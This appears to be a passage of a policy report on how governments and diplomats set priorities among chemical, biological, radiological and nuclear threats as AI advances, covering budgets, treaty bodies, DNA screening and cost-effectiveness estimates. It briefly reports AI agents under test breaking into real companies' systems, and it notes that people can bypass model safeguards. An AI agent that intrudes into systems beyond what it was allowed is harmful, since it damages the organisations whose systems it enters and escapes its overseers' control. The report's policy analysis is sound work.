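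Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It studies how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and researches ways to keep AI systems under control. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year, more than eight times the American sum, and over 100 technical staff. These figures don't show how much goes to CBRN work. The American centre can borrow weapons specialists from other departments, so its own budget understates what the government can put into a test. That arrangement weakens as the offices that employ those specialists shrink.

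Cyber security and CBRN work compete mainly for engineers who can build safe tests for AI agents, staff with security clearances, and managers' attention. In 2026, AI agents under test at leading developers broke into real companies' systems, which gave governments urgent incidents to investigate. Biologists and chemists are less likely to move to cyber work because their expertise doesn't qualify them to run computer investigations. Cyber tests have an advantage because they run entirely on computers and can produce results quickly, while the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks.

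The FBI's budget request gives a rough idea of how strongly cyber security competes for resources. It includes increases of $95.6 million for cyber operations and $216.1 million for securing networks and systems. If the Homeland Security unit moves into the cyber security agency, cyber security and work on weapons of mass destruction will compete within one organisation. Its director will have to decide whether an engineer spends the month on a network intrusion that has already happened or on a biological attack that may never come. The intrusion will usually take priority, and in many months it should, but if it always does, the unit will gradually lose its ability to prepare for an attack.

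### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

Changing a definition can move resources without any change in the threat. The strongest argument for designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction is the number of people it kills. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed about 48,000 people in the United States in 2024, almost 90 times the 546 confirmed deaths in START's worldwide record of ideologically motivated CBRN attacks and attempts over 35 years. Such drugs have also been used as a weapon. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas containing fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theatre where militants held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died.

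However, the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits using any toxic chemical, including fentanyl, as a weapon. The designation therefore adds little against a deliberate attack, and in practice it mainly adds drug smuggling to the work of weapons specialists. Drug dealing differs from terrorism in intent, because dealers want customers to survive and buy again, and in method, so nerve agent detectors in subways do nothing to prevent overdoses at home.

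Arnold and Mauroni object that a government cannot define weapons of mass destruction however it likes, because three treaties to which the United States belongs refer directly to them. They also say the designation exists only to justify controversial American military operations. Their legal point is strong, but their claim about motive is harder to prove, and the order's instructions to Homeland Security on smuggling suggest at least one other purpose.

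The FBI's request shows little sign so far that the label has merged the two budgets. The bureau lists its increase for "Cartels, Fentanyl, and Immigration Enforcement" under violent crime and describes the weapons programme separately. Staff time could still shift without the change appearing in the accounts. If officials later count drug enforcement as spending on weapons of mass destruction, the reported total could rise by billions without making the country better prepared for a chemical attack.

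### When "biothreat" includes natural disease

Arnold and Mauroni make the same objection to defence officials who stretch the word "biothreat" to cover natural outbreaks. They call this mission creep, when an office expands its work beyond its mandate, often without attracting Congress's attention or getting extra money. If the budget stays flat, each new task leaves less for protective suits and detectors.

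The broader meaning has practical advantages. Doctors who see the first patients in an outbreak may not know whether it is natural, and they need the same laboratories in either case. Natural disease can also disable a military unit. In 2020, COVID-19 infected more than 1,000 sailors on the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and kept the ship in port for weeks. A defence department that refused to prepare for natural disease would leave its forces exposed to the more common danger.

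But a broad mandate can make an office easier to cut. ODNI cited global health work when it argued for closing its centre, although the centre also tracked foreign weapons programmes. Officials who had lost interest in pandemics could close an office that also worked on deliberate threats.

Splitting the cost between the health and defence departments would settle much of this dispute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network of disease laboratories costs $50 million and averts 20 expected deaths a year from natural outbreaks and 2 from attacks, while the same sum spent on chemical protective equipment averts 4 deaths from attacks. If the defence department pays for the whole network, it averts half as many deaths from attacks as it would by buying the equipment. But if each department pays in proportion to its benefit, the health department contributes $45.5 million and the defence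 department $4.5 million. The defence department can then spend its remaining $45.5 million on equipment and avert about 5.6 deaths from attacks in total, compared with 4 if it spent everything on equipment. The health department would have to agree to pay, and in the United States different subcommittees of Congress write the spending bills that provide most of the two departments' money.

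## How diplomats set shared priorities

A head of government can settle a dispute between departments over money, but nobody can do that between states. Diplomats have no common budget to divide, and each government decides for itself which weapon it fears most. Governments share a set of treaties, but those treaties are divided by type of weapon.

### Why states struggle to agree on an order

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects civilian nuclear sites, mostly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is based in The Hague, and members of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention meet in Geneva. No treaty bans radiological weapons as a class. Each body is funded by its own members' dues, so no meeting decides how to divide money between chemical and biological work. The main rule that spans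 the treaties is United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, but does not rank the three types of weapon.

Consensus rules make shared priorities harder to set. NPT review conferences and meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the NPT conference's final document. OPCW members can vote when consensus fails, and in 2018 they voted to let the organisation's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

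Voting might not produce a ranking, though. Suppose a third of states rank nuclear threats first, biological second and chemical third. Another third rank them biological, chemical, nuclear, and the rest rank them chemical, nuclear, biological. Two-thirds of states then put nuclear ahead of biological, two-thirds put biological ahead of chemical, and two-thirds put chemical ahead of nuclear, so a majority will want to change part of any order the chair proposes. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and it arises even if every state votes honestly.

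States' fears differ widely. Ukraine's soldiers face chloropicrin at the front, and its government also worries about fighting around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, emphasises Russian obstruction in international forums, China's growing nuclear arsenal, and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025), made up of senior officials from seven rich democracies, named Iran, Russia's war in Ukraine, biological threats and emerging technologies in its annual statement. Russia and China are unlikely to endorse any list that puts their own arsenals at the top.

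### What the treaty bodies have to spend

The gap between the treaty bodies is very large. The table gives approximate regular budgets and staff in the mid-2020s, without voluntary gifts.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Verification duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A little over €400 million, including about €160 million for verification | About 2,500 | Checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons |
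| OPCW | About €80 million | About 500 | Inspects chemical plants and confirms the destruction of weapons |
| Biological convention's support unit | About $2 million, including members' meetings | 4 | None |

Even counting only its verification budget, the IAEA has dozens of times as much money as the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of the gap comes from the work that members have assigned to each body, so it doesn't mean that states consider nuclear weapons dozens of times as dangerous. IAEA inspectors cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites, where they measure material, fit seals and maintain cameras. The OPCW kept inspectors at chemical weapons destruction plants until the last declared stockpile was gone in 2023. The biological convention's support unit organises meetings, collects members' annual reports and helps them carry out the convention.

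Priority is still part of the explanation, because states chose not to give the biological convention inspectors. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats, since a small laboratory can do both peaceful and hostile work, and would expose companies' secrets. If they were right, a large inspectorate would have been a poor use of money however grave the threat. But that doesn't explain why the unit has only four people. Doubling its staff would cost roughly 1% of the OPCW's budget, and the extra staff could review new science or follow up on missing reports without inspecting anything.

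The IAEA's budget also funds no work that would prevent an accidental nuclear war. Its inspectors track nuclear material and have no role in how states run their early-warning systems. Accidental war, the AI-related nuclear risk that most worries weapons specialists, therefore has no treaty secretariat.

Donors get round the fixed budgets by earmarking gifts, which lets a government act on its own ranking without persuading others to share it. The Global Partnership, a group of donor states led by the G7, keeps a list of announcements of these gifts. In December 2025, the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain together gave the OPCW almost €7.7 million for its work in Syria and Ukraine, several times the annual cost of the biological convention.

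### The Global Partnership's attempt in 2025

The 31-member Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction came closer than any treaty body to setting priorities across all four weapon types. It matches donors' money and expertise with projects that reduce these threats, according to *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026). The country that chairs the G7, Canada in 2025, also chairs the Partnership and sets its agenda.

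Canada made new technologies a theme of its year. From 2 to 4 June 2025 it brought together weapons specialists, technology companies and academics at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre. *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), Wilton Park's summary of the meeting, lists several useful projects already under way. One uses a shared digital ledger to track international transfers of dual-use chemicals, and another, run by the police organisation INTERPOL, searches large amounts of data for early signs of biological threats. But the summary calls such efforts largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". A biological team might never hear that a chemical project had solved a problem they share.

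The workshop proposed a common risk framework with two tiers. In the first, the Partnership would assess risks to decide where to focus its own work. In the second, it would work with technology companies on the companies' assessments, and bring in regional partners and international organisations to help put the frameworks into practice. The main reason given was that partners lack time and money, particularly those in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A foreign ministry with two officials for all four weapon types cannot follow every forum or commission its own study of AI, but it could rely on a shared assessment instead.

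It would also give the ministry somebody else's priorities. According to the same summary, many governments in the Global South remain on the sidelines of these discussions, so the donors would probably write most of the framework. The proposal also leaves out the hardest part of a ranking, a way to weigh a likely chemical attack against an unlikely epidemic. It comes from a rapporteur's account of a conference, which does not bind any government.

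Canada had commissioned a background paper for the meeting from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In *A Critical Juncture* (2025), Cindy Vestergaard went through AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing in turn. That is a sensible way to survey what is new, but it doesn't compare weapons with one another, because AI appears in all four fields and 3D printing in several. She also pointed out that people trying to set standards for AI lack a shared vocabulary, which makes it difficult to draw up even a common list of risks.

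She thought that AI systems able to set and pursue their own goals might be a decade away, though she noted that agents for particular tasks were already in use. Her forecast looked dated about a year later, when AI agents under test were breaking into real companies' systems. A shared assessment that 31 governments take two years to negotiate could easily be wrong about AI by the time they adopt it.

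### What the members adopted and funded

By the end of 2025, members of the Global Partnership had launched a strategy and action plan on technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction, updated their biological goals, revised their chemical strategy and expanded their work against disinformation, according to Canada's outgoing message. Canada also set up a small coordination unit so that work would not stall each time the presidency changed hands.

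The diplomats did not rank the weapons. The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* explains that separate working groups deal with the threats because they are so different. Another group handles what the threats have in common, and in 2025 its members agreed on three subjects: trade and export controls, disinformation, and the benefits and risks of new technologies. The surveys of experts similarly found that people who disagree about the weapons can agree about the problems around them.

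Work on technology continued with a pilot called IMPACT WMD. The Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* describes an 18-month trial that started in spring 2026, so it should end in the second half of 2027. Participants will build a common vocabulary, use scenario exercises to identify the most significant risks and opportunities, and design small technology projects. The scenario exercises are the closest successor to the Wilton Park framework. The public description gives no budget and does not mention two tiers.

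The Government of Canada's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction-related Disinformation* (2026) records a grant of C$5 million from January 2026 to March 2028. The grant addresses disinformation, a problem common to all weapons of mass destruction. It will first fund work against Russia's false claims about such weapons in Ukraine, a target that most G7 governments had already agreed on.

The Partnership's projects give a rough picture of its priorities in practice. Davenport counts 344 in 158 countries in 2025:

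- Nearly half were on nuclear and radiological security, with Ukraine a priority.
- More than 100 were on biological threats, including laboratory security in Africa and Asia.
- Fifty-six, or about 16%, were on chemical security, including the search for undeclared weapons in Syria.

The number of projects is a poor measure of spending, since a training course and the protection of a nuclear plant each count as one. But the ranking by number of projects is almost the reverse of the ranking by frequency of attack in START's records, where chemical weapons account for most incidents. The total number of projects had also fallen by about a fifth from the 424 reported for 2024 in Arms Control Association's *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (2025).

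How members arrive at these numbers is less clear. The Global Partnership's *How We Work* describes members and partners meeting twice a year and using common threat assessments to set priorities. Global Affairs Canada's (2025) evaluation of Canada's threat-reduction programme describes a less systematic process. It found that selection was generally effective and based on need, but new projects typically came from existing relationships and from partners who attended conferences or meetings. A country that cannot afford to send anyone is therefore less likely to get a project, even if its risk is high.

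In February 2026 the research institute Chatham House completed the first independent evaluation of the whole Partnership. According to the Global Partnership's summary, the evaluators judged it the body best placed to coordinate such projects, but found that members' engagement was uneven, that outsiders saw it as a Western organisation, and that members lacked "a shared perception of a dominant compelling problem". Members had shared such a problem at the start. According to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, the first projects were mostly in Russia, where the Soviet Union had left weapons and materials that needed securing. Biological security moved up the agenda from 2014, followed by African laboratories and Ukraine, an order set more by events than by any risk calculation.

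France took over the Global Partnership's presidency for 2026. France's objectives are better governance, new members and more publicity, according to a welcome statement from the partnership (Global Partnership, 2026). All three address weaknesses that Chatham House found, and none is specific to one type of weapon.

### What the treaty forums have done about AI

The chemical weapons body has gone furthest. In July 2024 its director-general announced a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board. The group's 15 experts, from 14 member states, began a one-year mandate in January 2025 and met in The Hague and Shanghai. The United States and the European Union helped to pay for the group. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, contains the group's 16 recommendations. The work took much less time than the three-year projects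 that Blum had warned would be out of date before they finished.

The experts were most concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories. Inspectors and police have traditionally looked for people with rare skills and the places where they work. That approach becomes less useful if machines replace some of that skill and customers can run experiments remotely. The experts therefore want the OPCW to draw up a list of indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemical design platforms, and share it with member states. They also want it to keep a list of companies that sell such tools, with special attention to those that do not check their users.

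Half of the 16 recommendations concern the organisation's own verification, staff and training. For instance, AI could translate and sort members' chemical declarations, with an expert approving each record, and flag entries that do not match. The OPCW would need to hire data scientists for this, competing with companies that pay far more. The advisers did not say what the organisation should stop doing to afford them. Their task was to assess AI and chemistry, so they had no reason to ask whether a data scientist would prevent more harm working in Geneva instead.

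Members of the biological convention have discussed AI for longer than they have acted on it. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to try out a scientific advisory body for the convention, using AI as the test topic. The experts called for continuous review of AI's effects on biology. Members have discussed creating an advisory body in a working group they set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention, but any member can delay it under the consensus rule. Wilfred Wan, who directs work on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, still describes the talks as ongoing (Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*).

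In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software could help find inconsistencies in large amounts of data. But the convention gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory, and only around half of its members submit the annual reports they have promised. AI cannot check information that governments withhold, so members would still have to agree to share more, and the 2001 talks failed on that point.

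On nuclear weapons, states have mostly exchanged promises. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. In late 2025 more than 100 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, voted against this attempt to set a common standard. The vote does not prove that Washington had abandoned the principle, because a government can support human control and still oppose a resolution that invites other states to question its most secret systems.

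The promises also cover only part of the danger. A president can personally decide to launch because of a false warning from an AI model. Wan thinks diplomats have focused too narrowly on AI in command systems, and that the mixing of nuclear and conventional warfare is arguably more worrying. His example is Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers. If Russia had taken it for a Western attempt to disable its nuclear forces, the war could have escalated even with humans in charge of every decision.

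Wan suggests that NPT members create a subsidiary body to review new technology, and also wants hotlines and advance notice of military activities. The whole NPT membership would have to agree to the technology body, while a hotline needs the agreement of only two governments. Shortly before the 2026 review conference, the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2026) promised to seek the "broadest possible consensus" on strengthening the treaty, which could mean less than full agreement.

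### Export controls and the Global South

States that cannot get everyone to agree can form a smaller group, as they did with the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported ingredients. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls on Australia to show the same leadership on AI. It recommends that the existing group give AI priority, rather than that states create a new organisation. It also recommends that Australia first adopt binding domestic rules for AI developers, a system for reporting incidents and perhaps new rules on DNA synthesis.

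Export controls work less well on openly released AI models, which anyone can download without a licence, than on equipment such as reactor vessels, which officials can hold at a port. They would do more where AI needs physical equipment, such as machines for automated laboratories, and the Australia Group already controls some DNA synthesis machines. Even a successful effort would cover only chemical and biological weapons, because a separate group of suppliers handles nuclear exports. Neither group has any influence over early warning.

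The other difficulty is that the Australia Group includes India, Mexico and Argentina but not China, Russia or most developing countries. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up of about 120 mostly developing states, has long complained that such groups restrict peaceful trade under rules that outsiders had no part in writing. The chemical and biological conventions promise members access to peaceful technology. The movement also presses the nuclear powers to disarm, so many of its members would see a ranking that puts future AI-assisted terrorists ahead of existing warheads as an excuse for not disarming.

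These governments want different things. India has nuclear weapons, for example, while Mexico campaigns against them. But their demands on AI often concern access as much as danger. Morocco hosted the OPCW's first global conference on AI in October 2024, with 46 member states present. According to OPCW (2025), the conference highlighted the need to make AI's benefits available to all regions and to strengthen developing countries' ability to carry out the convention. The chemical advisers later proposed pairing states that are advanced in AI with states that are not. A health ministry without enough laboratories to identify ordinary outbreaks would benefit more from such help than from a high priority ranking for AI-designed pathogens.

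### A shared ranking or a division of labour

A ranking that all states accept is not realistic. The 31 members of the Partnership are mostly friendly to one another and still do not agree on the biggest problem. Adding Russia, China and the Non-Aligned Movement would make agreement harder, and the consensus rule would give each a veto.

Dividing the work may sacrifice less benefit than it seems to. In the earlier budget example, which uses invented figures, the first $100 million averts 20 expected deaths a year if spent on biology, 5 on nuclear escalation and 3 on chemical attack. Each further $100 million in a field averts half as many as the one before. If three groups of states have $100 million each, they can all follow one ranking with biology at the top, or each can take a different threat.

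| How three groups spend $100 million each (invented figures) | Deaths averted a year if the biological probability is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All on biology | 35 | 3.5 |
| One group on each threat | 28 | 10 |

If the ranking is right, dividing the threats among groups of states gives up a fifth of the benefit of following it, but if the biological threat is a tenth as likely as the ranking assumes, dividing them averts almost three times as many deaths. The states do not need to agree on that probability. Each group can choose the threat it fears most, as long as the groups choose different threats.

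In practice, diplomats often don't set shared priorities. Several donors may fund work in Ukraine or Syria while nobody deals with radiological sources in a country that gets less news coverage. States are also limited by their expertise, and one with excellent veterinary laboratories may have little to offer on nuclear smuggling. Dividing the work therefore requires someone to record who covers what and where the gaps are. The Partnership's project matching already does some of this, and the IMPACT WMD exercises could extend it to AI without forcing members to rank the four types of weapon. Governments would find it far easier to agree on which problems no one is working on than on how to rank them.

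Some work cannot be shared among donors. Canada can pay for a safer laboratory in Kenya, and Germany can pay for inspectors in Syria, but neither can add an independent check to Russian or American early-warning systems. Only the nuclear-armed states can do that. A division of labour among willing donors will therefore always favour materials, laboratories and training, and leave the prevention of accidental nuclear war to the governments least willing to discuss it in public.

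## What studies of countermeasures say about where money does most

Governments can compare countermeasures before they agree on which threat is worst. Officials can often find out what a measure costs and what it has achieved so far, even when nobody knows how likely an attack is. Some measures are also worth buying under several rankings of the threats.

The table compares eight measures. The health systems figure is a World Bank estimate cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The other figures are enacted or proposed government budgets, so they show what governments spend or propose to spend rather than how much the measures require.

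| Measure | Threats it covers | Where it acts | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance and basic health systems | Biological attacks and natural disease | Consequence, after a release | $1.9–3.4 billion a year worldwide for five years | Good for natural outbreaks, assumed for attacks |
| Stockpiled protective equipment and medicines | Chemical, and some biological and radiological | Consequence | $980 million for the US national stockpile in 2024 | Good for known agents, poor for unexpected ones |
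| Gene-synthesis screening | Biological | Acquisition | Companies pay for checks; $5 million a year proposed for US standards | Plausible against beginners, weak against states |
| Precursor and export controls | Chemical, biological and nuclear | Acquisition and production | Licensing staff and delayed trade | Historical, and hard to separate from other causes |
| Nuclear material security | Nuclear and radiological | Acquisition | $2.58 billion for US non-proliferation work in 2024 | Strong for nuclear, since no weapon works without fissile material |
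| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Accidental nuclear escalation | Errors in warning and decision | Mostly negotiating time | A few near misses; compliance is hard to check |
| Model safeguards | Mainly biological and chemical | Research and planning | Mostly paid by developers | Refusal tests and forecasts |
| Model testing | Whatever the testers choose, so far mainly biological | No stage directly; it guides other measures | About £66 million for Britain's whole AI institute in 2025 | Good for tracking knowledge, weak for predicting attacks |

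Only one of the eight acts directly on accidental nuclear war.

A government cannot add up the benefits of the different rows. If eight people attempt a biological attack, DNA screening that stops half of attempts would stop four on its own, but only two if model safeguards had already stopped four. FAS compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where serious failures happen when the holes line up. An extra layer is therefore worth most when it fails for different reasons from the layers a government already has.

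### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen orders by checking both the requested sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States and note that free, open-source tools have made compliance much cheaper.

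The return on screening depends on how likely a human-caused outbreak is. If the benefit is proportional to that probability, screening costs more than it saves when the true probability is less than about two-sevenths of the assumed probability. Given the 200-fold spread in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the true return for each £1 spent could be far above £3.50 or well below £1.

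RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares several policies in one model, to clarify the trade-offs rather than recommend a particular rule. The comparison helps a government choose between ways of screening, but not between screening and other countermeasures, such as antidotes for nerve agents.

NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology, expects screening to be most effective at catching accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers. A capable state or group could avoid it by making the material itself. Screening is therefore much more useful if AI mainly helps beginners, many of whom have to order the material, than if states gain the most, as weapons specialists expect.

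Another weakness is that some companies don't screen orders. The Center for Health Security (2025) describes the cost as modest, but says some companies skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage over competitors that screen. In 2021, only two countries required companies to screen orders, according to data cited by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*. If nine companies out of ten screen, an attacker who knows this will order from the tenth, so persuading the last company to screen may add more protection than persuading the first nine.

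*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A new executive order overrode that requirement in mid-2025. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, one bill would authorise $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop screening standards, including ways to measure whether screening works. Such measurements could settle part of the argument over screening at low cost.

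### What a year of life costs in biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether money does more good against ordinary biological attacks or against a disease that could end humanity. They priced a single package that would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank expected this to prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

From the World Bank's figures, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that the package would also cut deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20%. For extinction they assumed a cut of only 1%, because anyone who designed such a disease would probably design it to defeat medical treatment. They then used this formula:

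Cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

The cost per life-year saved is C / (N × L × R), where C is the cost of the package, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the harm that the package prevents. If one biological disaster a century kills 100,000 people, each of whom loses 50 years of life, the loss is 5 million life-years. A $250 billion package that prevents a fifth of that loss saves 1 million life-years, at $250,000 each. If the disaster killed 10,000 people, the cost would be $2.5 million per life-year. For the small attacks that happen about once a year and kill up to ten people, the cost is between $25 million and $250 million per life-year.

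Extinction has no historical rate, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three ways of estimating one:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.
- A study of risky laboratory research gave a yearly chance of a pandemic, which they multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would end humanity. They call this last number "somewhat arbitrary".
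- In past chemical and biological terrorism, attacks ten times as deadly were about a third as common. They extended this pattern, and a similar one for wars, to events that kill more than five billion people.

They also counted the people who would never be born. A population of ten billion on Earth for another 1.6 million years comes to more than 10 million billion life-years. The table shows the results with those future lives counted in full and with a discount of 5% a year, which makes lives in the distant future count for almost nothing.

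| How they estimated the extinction risk | Cost per life-year, future lives counted in full | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Pattern of past attacks and wars | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

If future lives count in full, preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing attacks on every estimate. If future lives are discounted, the cost varies by a factor of about 12,000 between estimates. At the lowest estimate, the package compares well with ordinary health care in rich countries, where $100,000 per year of healthy life is usually considered reasonable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that health care would be a better use of money on their two more conservative estimates.

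They conclude that even the discounted figures favour work on the worst cases over work on attacks with few casualties. This is true of attacks that kill up to ten people, but $16 million per life-year is much worse than the $250,000 to $2.5 million for biological disasters. Discounting would change the disaster figures much less, because it reduces the costs and the deaths together. The 1% cut in extinction risk is also a guess. If the package cut the risk by only 0.1%, every figure in the table would be ten times higher.

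The $250 billion cost is the same in every comparison, so a cheaper package with the same effects would improve all the figures equally. It matters more that the calculation counts only protection against deliberate attacks and extinction as benefits of the spending, although better health systems would also save people from ordinary epidemics.

*Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, an informal estimate posted on a forum, applies the 20% assumption to epidemics in general. It multiplies the average death rate from epidemics between 1500 and 2023 by today's population, which gives 1.61 million expected deaths a year. Combining several estimates, it finds that each $1 billion of yearly spending would reduce the burden by 3.46%. If each death means the loss of 42.4 years of healthy life, saving one year of healthy life would cost about $420.

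The death rate since 1500 includes centuries without vaccines or antibiotics, so this figure is probably too favourable. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, protection against natural disease would justify the spending by itself, and protection against attacks would add almost nothing to the cost. The estimate is for bringing very weak health systems up to a minimum standard, so a rich country's next $100 million would probably achieve less at home.

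There is much less evidence about laboratories. Williams, Lewis and colleagues write that there are no data on which laboratory safety and security measures work best or give the best value, so guidance relies on expert opinion and lessons from fields such as aviation. Their highest priority is better reporting of accidents and near misses. They describe one monitoring success in the Netherlands in 2022, when wastewater tests found poliovirus and led investigators to an infected laboratory worker without symptoms.

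### Working backwards for chemical and nuclear measures

All these estimates are for biological measures, so a minister cannot use them to decide whether the next $100 million should go to a health system, nerve agent antidotes or nuclear crisis management. Where no estimate of a measure's effect exists, the minister can instead calculate how large the effect would have to be to justify the cost.

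In the earlier invented example, nuclear escalation causes 5,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the government is willing to pay $10 million to avert one death. A programme of hotlines and crisis exercises that costs $10 million a year is worthwhile if it averts one expected death a year, which means cutting the risk by 0.02%. If the risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to cut it by 0.2%. Both reductions seem small, so the programme is likely to be worthwhile even if the estimate of the risk is badly wrong.

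Chemical attacks in the same example cause 10 expected deaths a year. A $100 million programme would have to prevent all of them for the lives saved to justify its cost, but it is assumed to prevent only three. It would therefore need other benefits, such as preventing injuries and panic or protecting soldiers abroad. The chemical programme needs stronger evidence than the other, though the calculation does not prove that either works.

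### Safeguards and tests for AI models

Developers can pay for safeguards without waiting for a treaty or a budget vote, but it is hard to say how many attacks safeguards prevent. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark that measures whether models refuse dangerous requests in biology, not how many attacks those refusals prevent. The forecasting study of safeguards implied that they can remove only the risk that AI adds. FAS also warns that people can bypass safeguards or download an open model that lacks them.

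Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that some developers give outside evaluators more access than others do, that companies often decide what to test, and that nobody has to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems.

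The results also need to be translated into estimates of risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model to do this from historical cases, expert judgement and the rates of comparable events. Unlike a benchmark score, an estimate of this kind could go straight into a budget calculation. In January, FAS (2026) reported that participants in its work on AI and biology saw serious limits in current tests, yet many were confident that governments could meaningfully reduce the risk now. These views are compatible because a government can improve DNA screening or public health without knowing exactly what the newest model can do.

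### Five questions and two lists of recommendations

FAS drew on workshops with over 300 participants for its report of May 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work. FAS did not seek consensus. It wanted policies that would remain useful whether AI turns out to be overhyped, an ordinary powerful technology or something much more autonomous. The shorter FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* puts its five questions for anyone proposing a policy in plain terms:

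1. Who or what is the actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What evidence does the proposal rely on?
3. What kind of risk is the main worry, such as accident, misuse or loss of control?
4. What evidence would change your mind?
5. Will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act?

For compulsory DNA screening, the main worry is misuse by a person, perhaps with AI's help. Researchers could place harmless test orders and learn within months how many companies miss them. For limits on AI in nuclear command, the worry is an accident involving an officer working with AI. The experiment with officers suggested earlier would supply some evidence, but the evidence from real systems is secret and may never reach the people who need it. Answering the questions shows that evidence is easier to get for screening, but not which proposal would save more lives.

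FAS groups its recommendations into a foundation and five pillars. The table lists them beside Bajema and Zarka's eight recommendations. Model weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

| FAS | Examples | What it mainly reduces | Nearest recommendations from Bajema and Zarka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation: government capacity | Permanent technical staff, and outside experts on call for crises | All three terms of the risk formula | Train policymakers and diplomats; build networks across government, industry and universities |
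| Pillar 1: testing and early warning | Tests based on specific routes to harm | Uncertainty | Set baselines and test a wide range of models often |
| Pillar 2: control of the technology | Protection of model weights, limits on access | Threat and vulnerability | None |
| Pillar 3: rules for use | Independent review and real human control in high-risk uses | Vulnerability and consequence | Agree limits on AI in nuclear systems |
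| Pillar 4: advantage for defenders | Early access to new models for trusted defenders | Threat and vulnerability | Use AI for monitoring and verification; develop tools against disinformation and suspicious purchases |
| Pillar 5: resilience | Public health, computer security, crisis communication | Consequence | Strengthen public health |

Bajema and Zarka's remaining recommendation is to strengthen nuclear safeguards and export controls, which has no close equivalent among the pillars. FAS gives much more attention to controlling the models. The difference matches each group's view of the main barrier. Weapons specialists rely on materials being hard to get, while FAS worries that capable models will spread before institutions are ready. Neither list includes a measure specifically for chemical or radiological weapons, although export controls would cover some of the ingredients.

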